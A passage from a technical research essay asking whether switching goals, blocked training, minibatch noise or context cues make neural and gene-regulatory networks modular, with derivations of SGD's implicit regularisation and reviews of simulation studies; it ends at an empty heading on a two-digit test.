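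*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) came closer to modularity with a nonlinear model of gene regulation. The targets were patterns built from four interchangeable parts, and three of them alternated during evolution. When the target switched every two generations, the network produced one compromise pattern that matched none of the three. When each target lasted 40,000 generations, the network could produce all three, along with three new combinations of the same parts. At two million generations per target it could produce only the first two targets, and at four million only the first. Unlike the matrix A, this network could settle into different patterns from different starting states, so it could store several incompatible answers. A penalty that favoured fewer connections gave it the full family of patterns, which no switching interval did.

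## How much variation over time remains in shuffled minibatches

The share of each domain in a shuffled minibatch still varies from step to step. This variation is tiny, hardly persists from one step to the next, and has only one systematic effect, which isn't specific to modules. These are reasons to doubt that it acts as a weaker form of switching.

### The size of the fluctuations

Suppose code makes up 10 per cent of a corpus and each batch contains 1,024 sequences drawn independently. The share of code in a batch then has a standard deviation of

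$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{1024}} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 0.9 percentage points. Roughly 95 per cent of batches contain between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent code. Under switching training with the same overall proportions, a batch is all code a tenth of the time and contains no code otherwise. The standard deviation is then 30 percentage points, which is 32 times as large.

The gap widens over longer stretches. In shuffled training, extra code in one batch doesn't make extra code in the next any more likely, so the average share over 100 steps varies by only 0.09 points. If switching holds each goal for 100 steps, the average over a block is still either 0 or 100 per cent, and the ratio is now 320. Weights that need many steps to respond therefore receive a nearly constant mixture in shuffled training. A network with fast-changing parts could respond sooner, but there would be little variation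 to respond to.

"Noise" in SGD usually means more than variation in the mix of domains. A batch gradient also varies with the particular pieces of code or fiction in the batch, even when the mix of domains stays the same. The variance from each source is proportional to 1/B for a batch of B sequences, so a larger batch reduces both by the same factor.

### One step on each task

Small fluctuations could still matter if their effects added up in one direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks at the current weights θ, and let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives (Hessians), which give the change in each gradient when the weights move. A step on task 1 moves the weights by −ηg₁. This changes the gradient of task 2 to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so a following step on task 2 leads to

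$$\theta_{12} = \theta - \eta(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\eta^3)$$

The opposite order gives the same expression with H₁g₂ in place of H₂g₁. The average over both orders is

$$\theta - \eta(g_1+g_2) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2) + O(\eta^3)$$

because, by the product rule, H₂g₁ + H₁g₂ is the gradient of g₁·g₂. This inner product is positive when a small step on one task also reduces the loss on the other, and negative when the tasks conflict. The extra term moves the weights uphill on it, towards places where the gradients agree. A single joint step of −η(g₁ + g₂) has no such term.

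But a single joint step isn't quite the right comparison. Mixed training would also take two steps, each with half of g₁ + g₂, and those two steps have a second-order term of their own, (η²/8)∇‖g₁ + g₂‖². Subtracting it leaves

$$-\frac{\eta^2}{8}\nabla\|g_1-g_2\|^2$$

as the effect of giving each task its own step. So alternation does favour agreeing gradients more than mixing does, though by less than the first formula suggests.

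Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, used a different baseline, the smooth path that gradient descent would follow if its steps were infinitely small. Compared with this path, a joint step has a slight bias towards disagreeing gradients, and two separate steps, averaged over their order, have no term in g₁·g₂. One can therefore say either that switching favours agreement or that joint steps favour conflict, depending on the baseline, but the difference between the two schedules is the same.

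Any one order of the two minibatches also leaves the term ±(η²/2)(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂). Its sign depends on which minibatch comes first, so it cancels in the average over orders. The difference in parentheses is called the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. Dherin conjectured that it might be linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one.

### Longer blocks

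With k steps on each task, the agreement term grows to (k²η²/2)∇(g₁·g₂), while the first-order movement grows only to kη(g₁ + g₂). The ratio of the agreement term to the first-order movement is therefore about kη/2 times the curvature of the loss. With a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.001, this ratio is 0.05 per cent for single steps and 5 per cent for blocks of 100 steps.

The same growth appears in the analysis of Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. Reptile picks a task, takes k gradient steps on it, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats with another task. With k = 1 this is ordinary SGD on the average loss. For larger k, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, found an additional term, with a relative weight of η(k − 1)/2, that raises the inner product between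 gradients on different minibatches of the *same* task. The term helps what the network learns from one batch carry over to the next batch of that task, but it doesn't bring different tasks into agreement.

In one demonstration by Nichol and colleagues, every task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase. The waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on the average loss can do no better than output zero. Reptile found starting weights from which 32 steps on ten sampled points were enough to fit a new wave. This is the kind of fast re-adaptation that MVG is supposed to reward, and the explanation doesn't involve modules. Their second, informal explanation is that Reptile moves towards a point close to the solutions of every task, which is much like the tentative account of MVG in Langdon's bibliography.

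It would be easy to conclude that longer blocks push harder towards agreement than mixing does. They don't, at least to second order. Over the same stretch, mixed training takes 2k steps, and its own second-order terms grow just as fast. Counting the pairs of steps in both schedules leaves a difference of

$$-\frac{k\eta^2}{8}\nabla\|g_1-g_2\|^2$$

which grows only in proportion to k, as the first-order movement does. The part that grows faster is the Lie bracket. In practice this means that longer blocks leave the network leaning further towards whichever task came last.

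### What shuffling leaves

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a general version of this for one pass through a dataset in m batches. Averaged over every possible order of the batches, and for small steps, SGD stays close to the smooth descent path of a modified loss,

$$\tilde{C}(\theta) = C(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla \hat{C}_k(\theta)\|^2$$

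where C is the average loss over the data and Ĉₖ the loss on batch k. The second term is an implicit regulariser, a penalty that nobody wrote into the loss but that finite steps introduce anyway. Every order of the batches has a mirror image, and the two together cancel the effects of order. Only the composition of the batches remains.

Part of the regulariser penalises the spread of the batch gradients around their mean, and Smith and colleagues showed that this part shrinks as 1/B. For a corpus with a share p of code, the contribution from differences between code and the rest is

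$$\frac{\eta}{4B}\,p(1-p)\,\|g_{\text{code}}-g_{\text{other}}\|^2$$

If every batch came from a single domain, the same expression would hold without the B. So shuffled batches of 1,024 sequences still push gradients towards agreement, but only about a thousandth as strongly as single-domain batches would.

Even this small remainder depends on how the program draws the data. In a single pass, each example appears exactly once, so a batch with too much code leaves slightly less code for later batches. If the draws are fully independent, two successive batches are as likely to deviate from the corpus in the same direction as in opposite directions. Their second-order term is then, on average, the same as for two steps on the full corpus, so the average push towards agreement disappears at this order.

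### When the expansion fails

All of these results assume that the gradients change little over the steps considered. For a single task with curvature h, k steps multiply the gradient by (1 − ηh)ᵏ, which the expansion approximates as 1 − kηh. When η is small, both factors are about 0.90 at kηh = 0.1, but at kηh = 1 the true factor is about 0.37 and the approximation is 0. At kηh = 2, the approximation has the wrong sign.

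*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), which introduced this kind of analysis for full-batch gradient descent, gives a limit on the step size proportional to R/M, where M bounds the gradient within a distance R of the starting point. The analysis of shuffled batches needs a much stricter condition, that mη is small, where m is the number of batches in a full pass. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. The analysis also assumes plain SGD, whereas language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the formulas above don't transfer directly. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) carries out the corresponding analysis for Adam.

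In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on pairs of two-class tasks in both orders. After one step on each task, with η at most 0.01, the difference between the two orders' final weights matched the Lie bracket formula to within about one per cent. Over hundreds of steps, the formula no longer gave the size of the effect. The bracket early in the second task still ranked the task pairs fairly well by how much the order changed the loss on the first task, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.83. In a convolutional network that had reached only 78 per cent accuracy, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.29. These tests measured the part that cancels when the two orders are averaged. The agreement term consists of the same two products, H₂g₁ and H₁g₂, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more reliable.

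In *Commute Your Domains*, Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian. They raised the share of one language by 15 to 45 percentage points for 4,000 steps, then lowered it by the same amount for another 4,000, so the total amount of each language stayed the same. The order changed the losses, which were around 3, by 0.004 to 0.035, or about one per cent at most. The bracket predicted the direction of the changes at three of four checkpoints. Since these large, sustained shifts had so little effect, random fluctuations of one percentage point that last a single step seem unlikely to do much.

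Agreement between gradients also only partly explains the effect of training order. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) predicts which of two training orders transfers better. On the language model Llama-3.2-1B, predictions based on the angle between the gradients were right 77.5 per cent of the time, and a score based on the Lie bracket did 16.2 points better.

In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) varied the block length. They sorted text from ten domains into single-domain batches, then arranged these in blocks of L batches from the same domain. When they continued training an existing GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, single-domain batches in random order (L = 1) did nearly as well as fully mixed ones. When they trained a model of the same size from scratch, mixed batches did better than every block length from 1 to 2,048. That run had about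 20,500 steps, so the longest setting was one-pass blocked training, with roughly one block per domain.

In the same experiments, Baumann and colleagues compared Reptile's rule, which keeps only a fraction of the movement from each block, with cutting the step size by the same fraction. These agree to first order but weight the interactions within a block differently, so the comparison shows where higher-order terms start to matter. At L = 1 the two methods performed almost identically. At L = 512, keeping 60 per cent of the movement gave an improvement of 0.463 bits per token, against 0.412 for the smaller steps and 0.386 for ordinary training. Blocks of 512 steps are probably far too long for any second-order formula to hold, so the result is evidence that the schedule matters, but it doesn't confirm the mathematics.

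Training can reach the same final solution even when the expansion fails. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) studied linear classifiers trained on each task for a fixed number of steps, in cyclic or random order. If a single classifier can separate the classes in all the tasks, the trained classifier converges in direction to the widest-margin separator that pooled training would find, even though each task alone may pull it towards a very different one.

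### Agreeing gradients without modules

This would help modularity only if agreement led to modules, and there is some reason to think it might. If two tasks use disjoint sets of weights, a step on one never changes the gradient of the other, and both g₁·g₂ and the Lie bracket are zero everywhere. As Rukhovich and colleagues point out, the order of training then makes no difference, and the result depends only on how much data each domain supplies. A fully modular network could train on all the code first and all the fiction afterwards without forgetting anything.

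But sharing weights also removes conflict, and by this measure it does so better than separating them. Suppose two tasks need the same feature, such as a detector for the end of a sentence. If they share its weights, their gradients on those weights point in the same direction and g₁·g₂ is positive. If each task has its own copy, the inner product is zero. The penalty on ‖g₁ − g₂‖² gives the same ranking, since it is zero for identical gradients but not for gradients on separate weights. Pushing the gradients to agree therefore favours the shared detector over two separate modules.

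The inner product also does not distinguish modular networks from non-modular ones that perform the same task. In the 2 × 2 matrix model, without the penalty on large entries, the gradient for goal 1 always points along (1, 1) in each row and the gradient for goal 2 along (1, −1). They are therefore perpendicular both at the identity matrix and at the matrix whose entries are all 1/2. Similarly, in the six-node network, the gradients for the two outputs are perpendicular when the hidden units are a + b and a − b, as they are when each output has its own hidden unit. More generally, rotating the activity of a linear hidden layer leaves every inner product between gradients unchanged, so no term built from these products can favour networks whose functions line up with individual units.

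Whatever the network's structure, the penalty vanishes where both tasks have reached their lowest loss, because both gradients are zero there. Smith and colleagues note that for networks that can fit every training example, the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. The penalty can then affect which of these minima training reaches, but it can't give one a lower loss than another. A language model can't fit its corpus exactly, so the penalty can persist in principle.

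Measurements from pretraining suggest there is little conflict to remove to begin with. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gradients of different domains during mixed training. In a model with 1 billion parameters trained on six languages, the cosine of the angle between two languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1. In a 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text, the cosine between domains was mostly positive. Values near zero are weak evidence either way, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Positive values are more informative, because they require the domains to share at least some weights.

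### Skills that take turns

Training itself also produces a much larger variation over time. A skill that the network has mastered contributes little to the gradient, so the skills that dominate the gradient can change while the proportions of the data stay fixed.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two sparse-parity tasks, in which a network has to report whether two particular bits in a long string differ. The tasks used different bits, and one task appeared ten times as often as the other. A two-layer network trained with Adam made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long one might expect from its frequency.

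A simplified model from the same work shows how far the gradient can shift. Let u₁ and u₂ be the fractions of the two tasks still to be learned. Each task contributes to the gradient in proportion to its frequency times its u, and u falls at a rate proportional to that contribution, so u₂ = u₁^0.1 throughout training.

| Progress on the common task | Unlearned part of the rarer task | Rarer task's share of the gradient |
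|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.79 | 44% |
| 99% | 0.63 | 86% |

The data contain the same mixture in every row. Compared with this, a fluctuation of 0.9 percentage points from sampling is negligible.

The optimiser determines how quickly the second task follows. In the simplified setting with plain SGD, learning the rarer task took time roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Liu and colleagues also tried SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The common task's gradient determines nearly all the signs while it is large. Once it has faded, the rarer task's gradient determines them and the network learns that task at full speed, so the rarer task takes at most about twice as long as the common one. Adam's learning time for the rarer task fell between those of SGD and SignGD.

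A network can also learn skills one after another when they occur equally often. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two parities of two bits each, along with the parity of all four bits. The network began to make progress on the four-bit task just after it had learned the other two. When they replaced the four-bit task with one on four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later, which suggests that it had been reusing the two smaller solutions. They used all 10,000 training examples at every step, so this sequence arose from a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, without sampling noise.

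This resembles a change of goal only in its effect on the gradient. When MVG replaces AND with OR, the old goal leaves the loss, and a network can lose its solution to that goal without immediately raising the loss. Under a fixed mixture, the skills already learned stay in the loss. If progress on the rarer parity starts to damage the common one, the common one's gradient grows again and corrects the damage. The sequence also doesn't repeat. The network learns each skill mainly in one period, so it never has to re-adapt, and a design that re-adapts quickly has no advantage. Reusing the two-bit solutions even favours later skills that build on earlier ones over skills that stay separate.

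Modules would still have made training faster. Liu and colleagues trained a network to square two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99 per cent of examples. In nearly all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn the second square as the first. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, it learned both in about the same time in most runs. But they had to split it by hand. Gradient descent follows the slope of the current network's loss, which doesn't reflect the time a split would save.

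## Whether one network can satisfy all the goals at once

In the linear model of 2009, one matrix could satisfy both goals because they never required different outputs for the same input. The retina goals conflict. When an image has only a left object, the correct output is 0 under AND and 1 under OR, so no fixed function can satisfy both. Whether the goals conflict matters more than block length or sampling noise, because it determines whether mixed training has a solution.

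### One image, two right answers

Let L be 1 if the left half of the retina shows an object and 0 otherwise, and let R be the same for the right half. Suppose mixed training picks each example's goal at random with equal probability, and nothing in the input shows which goal applies.

| L | R | L AND R | L OR R | Output with the lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
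| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle rows follow from a short calculation. If the network outputs y for an image with one object, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-y)^2$$

which is smallest at y = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If OR applies in a share p of the examples, the best output is p and the remaining error is p(1 − p). A larger network or longer training can't reduce it. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, has its minimum in the same place, with the network giving the answer 1 a probability of p.

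The compromise in the table, (L + R)/2, solves neither task, but it still requires the network to detect both objects, so mixing the goals doesn't remove the shared sub-tasks. It does remove the final AND or OR, the only part that a modular network would have to change at each switch. The compromise is even easier to divide into parts than either goal, because two unconnected subnetworks could each supply half of the output, whereas AND and OR both need a step that responds to L and R jointly.

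If the output can only be 0 or 1, as in a logic circuit, no such compromise exists. Any answer to an image with one object is right for one goal and wrong for the other. So when all four cases are equally common, every function that is right in the top and bottom rows scores 75 per cent on average. These functions include AND, OR and the function that outputs L and ignores the right half of the retina. Under this scoring, mixing the goals without a cue therefore removes the reason to detect both objects.

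Switching goals during training avoids conflicting right answers for the same image, because the network trains on only one goal at a time, but it has to re-adapt whenever the goal changes.

### Adding a context cue

Suppose the network also receives a ninth input, c, which is 0 when the goal is AND and 1 when it is OR. Each combination of L, R and c then has a single right answer, which is 1 if at least two of the three are 1. The two goals now form one fixed function, the majority of L, R and c, and mixed training can reduce the network's error to zero.

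A single unit can carry out the final step. Without the cue, a unit that outputs 1 when L + R > 1.5 computes AND, and lowering its threshold to 0.5 makes it compute OR. With the cue, the unit can output 1 when

$$L + R + c > 1.5$$

For c = 1, this is the same condition as L + R > 0.5. The input c has the same effect as changing the threshold, so the network produces the right behaviour at run time without changing its weights.

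Because the network doesn't need to re-adapt, modules lose the advantage they were supposed to have under MVG. Any network that computes the majority function has zero loss, whether modular or not.

The cue also makes it possible for modules to correspond to goals. One subnetwork could compute AND from all eight pixels and another could compute OR from the same pixels, with c selecting between them. In the networks that Kashtan and Alon reported, the modules corresponded to the two sides of the retina, and both goals depend on both sides. Dividing the network by goal is wasteful because each subnetwork has to detect both objects, but the loss is zero with either division.

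Training on both goals constrains the network more than training on one, as it did in the linear model. For AND, the network doesn't have to distinguish images with one object from images with none, and for OR, it doesn't have to distinguish one object from two. The majority function requires it to distinguish all three cases. But the network only needs the number of objects to do this, and it can compute that number without representing L and R separately.

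A cue also changes training that switches between goals. Suppose the detectors for L and R already work, and training changes only the final unit's threshold t and its weight w on the cue c, which is 0 in AND blocks and 1 in OR blocks. The effective threshold is t in AND blocks and t − w in OR blocks, and the loss is its squared distance from 1.5 in AND blocks and from 0.5 in OR blocks. Training starts at t = 1.5 and w = 0 and runs to convergence in each block. The first OR block has to lower t − w by 1, and gradient descent splits the change equally between t and w, which gives t = 1 and w = 0.5. The next AND block returns t to 1.5 but doesn't change w, because w has no effect when c = 0. After the second OR block, t is 1.25 and w is 0.75.

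The distance from w to its final value of 1 halves in every cycle, as the unwanted matrix entry did when the solution lines met at 45 degrees, so each switch requires less re-adaptation than the one before. In this small example, switching training with a cue converges to the same solution as mixed training with a cue, but more slowly.

Cues can also be unreliable. If c indicates the right goal with probability q, and the goals are equally common, the best output for an image with one object is q when c = 1 and 1 − q when c = 0. The remaining error is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a useless cue (q = 0.5), 0.09 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, and zero for a perfect cue. Contradictory goals correspond to a useless cue, and fully cued goals to a perfect one. Text is close to the fully cued case, because the kind of text is usually clear from the text itself.

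### The season-sensor objection

*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects the posts of the 2022 project on modularity. A reader of the introductory post objected to the project's experiments, citing the difference between cued and uncued goals.

The reader's example was a soil microbe with a life cycle of about a week. Some generations are born in winter and others in summer, and the two seasons require different behaviour. A lineage could evolve the winter behaviour again every winter, or its genome could encode a season sensor that triggers the right behaviour, so that the same genome works all year. The reader thought the MVG experiments lacked anything like the sensor, saw no strong reason to expect modules from them despite the published result, and suggested testing a version with the sensor.

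Such sensors exist, even in organisms that live for much less than a season, such as cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that get their energy from sunlight. According to the John Innes Centre's *‘Ice bucket challenge’ reveals that bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, colonies that had lived through a series of short days, with eight hours of light each, had a survival rate of 75 per cent when researchers exposed them to icy cold, up to three times the rate of colonies that hadn't. One short day wasn't enough, and six to eight worked best. The length of the day made no difference in bacteria without the genes for the biological clock.

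*Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) reports that these bacteria live for only about five hours in the laboratory before they divide, so six to eight days is roughly 30 to 40 generations. A genetic algorithm that switched goals every 20 generations would have changed its goal by then, and the population would have had to re-adapt by mutation. The cyanobacteria instead prepare for the cold with the genes they already have, using day length as a context cue.

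The project's researchers conceded that MVG, as they had described it, didn't directly cover the microbe with a sensor, but replied that a 2010 biological model did and that its dynamics were almost identical to MVG's. Both cases involve two loss functions that share many sub-tasks. With a sensor, the microbe has already evolved adaptations to each loss function, and the right starting conditions activate them, so it doesn't have to evolve them again after every change.

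The reply is right about the two loss functions, but "almost identical" is too strong. An organism with a sensor doesn't need to re-adapt, so if it becomes modular, there must be another reason.

### Gene networks with two patterns to produce

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, proposed that the reason is interference. They simulated networks of ten genes that switch each other on and off. A network starts with some genes active and others inactive, updates them step by step, and usually settles into a stable pattern. The same network can reach different patterns from different starting states, much as cells with the same genome become different tissues.

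Each of 200 populations evolved for 500 generations under selection for one pattern, I. For the next 1,500 generations, selection favoured networks that produced both I and a new pattern, II, in which five genes had the same state as in I and five had the opposite state. A network had to settle into I from starting states close to I, and into II from starting states close to II, so the starting state served as the context cue. Fitness was the average of the scores for the two patterns, so from generation 500 onwards the populations evolved under one fixed objective, as in mixed training with a cue.

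Modularity increased in most of the 200 populations. In one, the raw Q score of the fittest network rose from 0.18 to 0.39; the maximum for two groups of equal size is 0.5. The five genes that kept their state tended to form one module, and the five that changed it another. Modularity stayed at its new level for at least 10,000 more generations. It didn't rise in populations selected for pattern I the whole time, so extra generations alone don't explain the increase.

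The reason becomes clear from what a single gene has to do. Each gene has the state +1 (active) or −1 (inactive), and it becomes active when the influences of its regulators add up to more than zero. For any one gene, let A be the total influence from the constant genes and B the total influence from the changing genes while the network is in pattern I. In pattern II, A stays the same and B becomes −B. A gene that must be active in both patterns needs A + B > 0 and A − B > 0, which means

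$$A > |B|$$

A gene that must be active in pattern I and inactive in pattern II needs A + B > 0 and A − B < 0, which means B > |A|. Every gene must therefore receive more influence from its own group than from the other one. Under selection for pattern I alone, an active gene only needs a positive total, whichever group the influence comes from.

The condition limits connections between the groups but doesn't rule them out. A gene with three equally strong regulators can have one from the other group. The evolved networks had about two or three regulators per gene, which probably explains why they became more modular but not completely so.

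This is close to the linear model with its two goals. A constant gene and a changing gene that are both active in pattern I have the states (1, 1) in pattern I and (1, −1) in pattern II, which are the two inputs in the 2 × 2 example. The product of two genes' states, averaged over both patterns, is 1 or −1 for genes in the same group and 0 for genes in different groups. The pooled correlations therefore divide into two blocks, and so do the networks.

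The same reasoning explains why the two patterns have to overlap for modularity to rise. Modularity also rose when they differed in three genes or in seven, and when Espinosa-Soto and Wagner drew both patterns at random and discarded pairs that differed in fewer than two genes. It didn't rise when all ten genes differed, even though networks that could produce both patterns evolved in every population. No genes then stay constant, so there are none to keep apart from the changing ones. The new pattern also adds almost nothing to the task, because reversing every gene reverses every sum. Apart from ties, a network that holds pattern I therefore already holds its reverse.

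In another 100 populations, selection favoured pattern I for the first 500 generations, patterns I and II for the next 1,500, and all three patterns for the last 3,000. Modularity rose when pattern II was added and again when pattern III was added, and the number of modules also grew. Genes 0 and 6 changed together across the first two patterns and became increasingly likely to share a module. That likelihood fell abruptly after pattern III required them to change separately.

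The networks also adapted quickly to some new goals. After 3,000 generations under three patterns, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner added a fourth that combined one half of pattern II with the other half of pattern III. Fitness rose much faster than in control populations given a random fourth pattern. MVG is supposed to select for this ability to adapt, but these populations had it even though their goals had never alternated. Because the experiment varied the fourth pattern and not the networks' modularity, it shows that the networks could easily recombine what they had learned, but not that modularity was the reason.

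Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that MVG requires genetic change after each change of goal, while their mechanism requires one genotype to behave differently under different conditions. One piece of biological evidence for MVG is that bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones. But bacteria also respond to their surroundings by switching genes on and off, so this finding fits either mechanism.

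### Variants in which modularity didn't rise

Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, had much less success evolving modules. They simulated a host and a parasite that imitates it, as cuckoos imitate the eggs of other birds. Parasites scored well if their gene pattern resembled that of a randomly chosen host, and hosts did if theirs differed from that of a randomly chosen parasite. Under strong selection, both populations ended up alternating between one pattern and its exact opposite.

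The networks became very good at this change without becoming modular. Mutations at many different places could reverse the whole pattern. Once a mutation had used up one such place, another usually appeared, which is the "whack-a-mole" of the title. This is a real example of a worry raised in the 2022 project, that repeated switching might favour tangled networks that happen to handle the switch well.

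A complete reversal leaves no genes constant, so Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's account gave no reason to expect modules. Shin and MacCarthy therefore tried a variant in which only half the genes took part in the contest and the other half had to keep their original states, but modularity still didn't rise. It also didn't rise when they combined features of their model with features of the 2010 model. They concluded that modularity evolves only under very specific conditions.

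Their results don't undermine the 2010 finding, because they also ran the original model and reproduced the rise in modularity. By their description, the hybrids still took the targets for the changing half of the genes from the opposing population. Those targets came one after another as the opponent evolved, and no network had to produce two patterns from two starting states. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against alternating targets in this type of model than against simultaneous ones.

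They also tested Kashtan and Alon's logic goals in a single population without parasites. The networks had four input genes and six other genes, one of which gave the output. The goal changed every 50 generations between the AND and OR versions of the two-XOR task. Modularity didn't increase, although some connections became lasting switch points, where a mutation could turn a network suited to one goal into one suited to the other.

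This looks like a second, though weak, failure to replicate the 2005 result. The average fitness in these populations never rose above 0.75 for either goal, or 12 correct outputs out of 16. A network can get 12 right by always outputting 0 under the AND goal or always outputting 1 under the OR goal. So a population could reach this average without computing a single XOR, and it would then have no shared sub-tasks to put into modules. Some networks must have done better, since Shin and MacCarthy counted a switch point only if the mutated network got more than 12 outputs right for the other goal. But if most of the population hadn't learned the task, we can learn little from the test about how networks that have learned it are organised.

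### Which conditions matter

Shin and MacCarthy listed three main differences between their model and the 2010 model. Their model used real numbers for connections and gene activity instead of a few discrete values, alternated between targets instead of applying them together, and used mutations as disturbances instead of random changes to the starting state. They suspected that the type of disturbance mattered most.

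Later simulations make that explanation less likely. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, again selected networks for two patterns at once, and 475 of 500 populations learned to produce both. He used the division into constant and changing genes to measure modularity, in standard deviations above random networks with the same number of connections. Average modularity rose from −0.14 with selection for one pattern to 2.57 with selection for two. Disturbing the starting states more often increased the effect, but modularity rose even without disturbances. It also rose when the connections had real-valued strengths, although the genes were still either on or off.

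The most obvious remaining difference is the timing of the targets, though nobody seems to have changed it alone while keeping the rest of the 2010 model the same. In one set of runs, Espinosa-Soto selected for both patterns from the first generation, and the average score after 10,000 generations was 2.17. Even the single change of objective in the earlier design was therefore unnecessary.

Sparse connections weren't necessary either. In these simulations, adding a second pattern raised modularity less in denser networks, but even with about 70 of the 100 possible connections present, the average score rose from 0.07 under one pattern to 1.29 under two. When networks were selected for only one pattern, making them sparser did not make them more modular than chance.

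Real gene networks are consistent with this idea but don't test it well. Espinosa-Soto examined 12 published plant and animal networks that can each settle into several stable patterns, and found that every one was more modular than comparable random networks. He didn't compare them with real networks that produce only one pattern, so the result can't show that having several patterns causes modularity.

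Simultaneous goals can therefore produce modules without any switching, but only under narrow conditions. The goals must partly overlap, the network must have some way to determine which goal applies, and connections between modules must interfere with correct answers.

Interference is the hardest of these conditions to apply to an ordinary neural network. In the simulations of two patterns, selection specified the state of all ten genes, so every gene had to satisfy a condition such as A > |B|. In a network with hidden layers, the loss specifies only the outputs. A hidden unit may respond to any mixture of L, R and c, as long as later layers can recover the majority from it. Connections that would have ruined a gene pattern may therefore do no harm.

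## Small networks under switching, blocked and mixed training

In a network with hidden layers, the loss constrains only the outputs, so theory can't settle whether changing goals or mixed ones produce modules. Experiments could, but most of them compare one schedule against a fixed goal. Of those that compare schedules with each other, most measure accuracy and forgetting, and only a few measure modularity. The differences in modularity they report are small or have more than one possible cause.

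### A failed replication of the retina result

The 2022 project on selection theorems tried to reproduce the best-known evidence for MVG. It evolved small networks on the retina task, without a context cue, under either a fixed AND goal or switching goals, and measured modularity with the rescaled Q score. The networks were non-modular under the fixed goal, as in 2005, but they were also non-modular under switching goals across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and rules for choosing parents.

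The project used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon's for deciding which networks reproduce, and it left the logic circuits for later. The researchers argued that such details shouldn't matter much if MVG is as general as its supporters think. That seems fair, since an effect that is supposed to explain modularity across biology should also appear under a different selection rule.

A related result suggests that penalizing connections may matter more than switching goals. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks on almost the same retina task, with the goal fixed at "L AND R", and penalized each network for its connections. The penalized networks had one module for each side of the retina, much like the networks reported in 2005, while networks evolved without the penalty were not modular. When the goal was then changed once, from AND to OR, the modular networks adapted faster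 than the others. So modules can help networks adapt to a new goal even if changing goals didn't produce them.

*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020), which applies MVG to image classifiers, points out that Kashtan and Alon's original simulations also penalised networks whose number of components exceeded a threshold. If the same penalty applied to the fixed-goal runs, it can't alone explain the modularity found in 2005, because those runs stayed non-modular. But switching goals may not have produced modularity without the penalty.

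### Tuning to a single switch

After the failed replication, the project suspected that repeating one switch had favoured tangled networks tuned to that switch. Such networks are easy to construct. Suppose that one group of hidden units detects "L AND R" and another detects "L OR R", each using all eight pixels, and that the output is

$$p\cdot(L \text{ AND } R) + q\cdot(L \text{ OR } R)$$

With p = 1 and q = 0 the network computes AND, and with p = 0 and q = 1 it computes OR. Switching between these goals changes only two weights, and the network has no separate detectors for the left and right objects. Changing the same two weights also adapts it to some new goals. For example, p = −1 and q = 1 give "exactly one object". But no choice of p and q gives "a left object without a right one", because the output is q for a lone object on either side. A network with separate detectors could learn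 this goal by changing only the part that combines their outputs.

The project's remedy is to use random goals that share sub-tasks and never repeat. This requires a large set of goals, but the retina task has only 16, because it combines two yes-or-no sub-tasks, and some of those goals ignore one side or both. The project therefore suggested using pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network would see two digits, x and y, and have to output ax + by, with new values of a and b at every switch. These values would affect the network only through the loss, not as inputs.

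The remedy rules out some tangled solutions but not all of them. Any such goal can also be written as

$$ax+by = \frac{a+b}{2}(x+y) + \frac{a-b}{2}(x-y)$$

so a network that has computed x + y and x − y can reach each new goal by changing two output weights, exactly like a network that has computed x and y. Quick re-adaptation requires two independent combinations of the digits, but it doesn't require a separate unit for each digit. The six-node network had the same ambiguity.

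### The two-digit test

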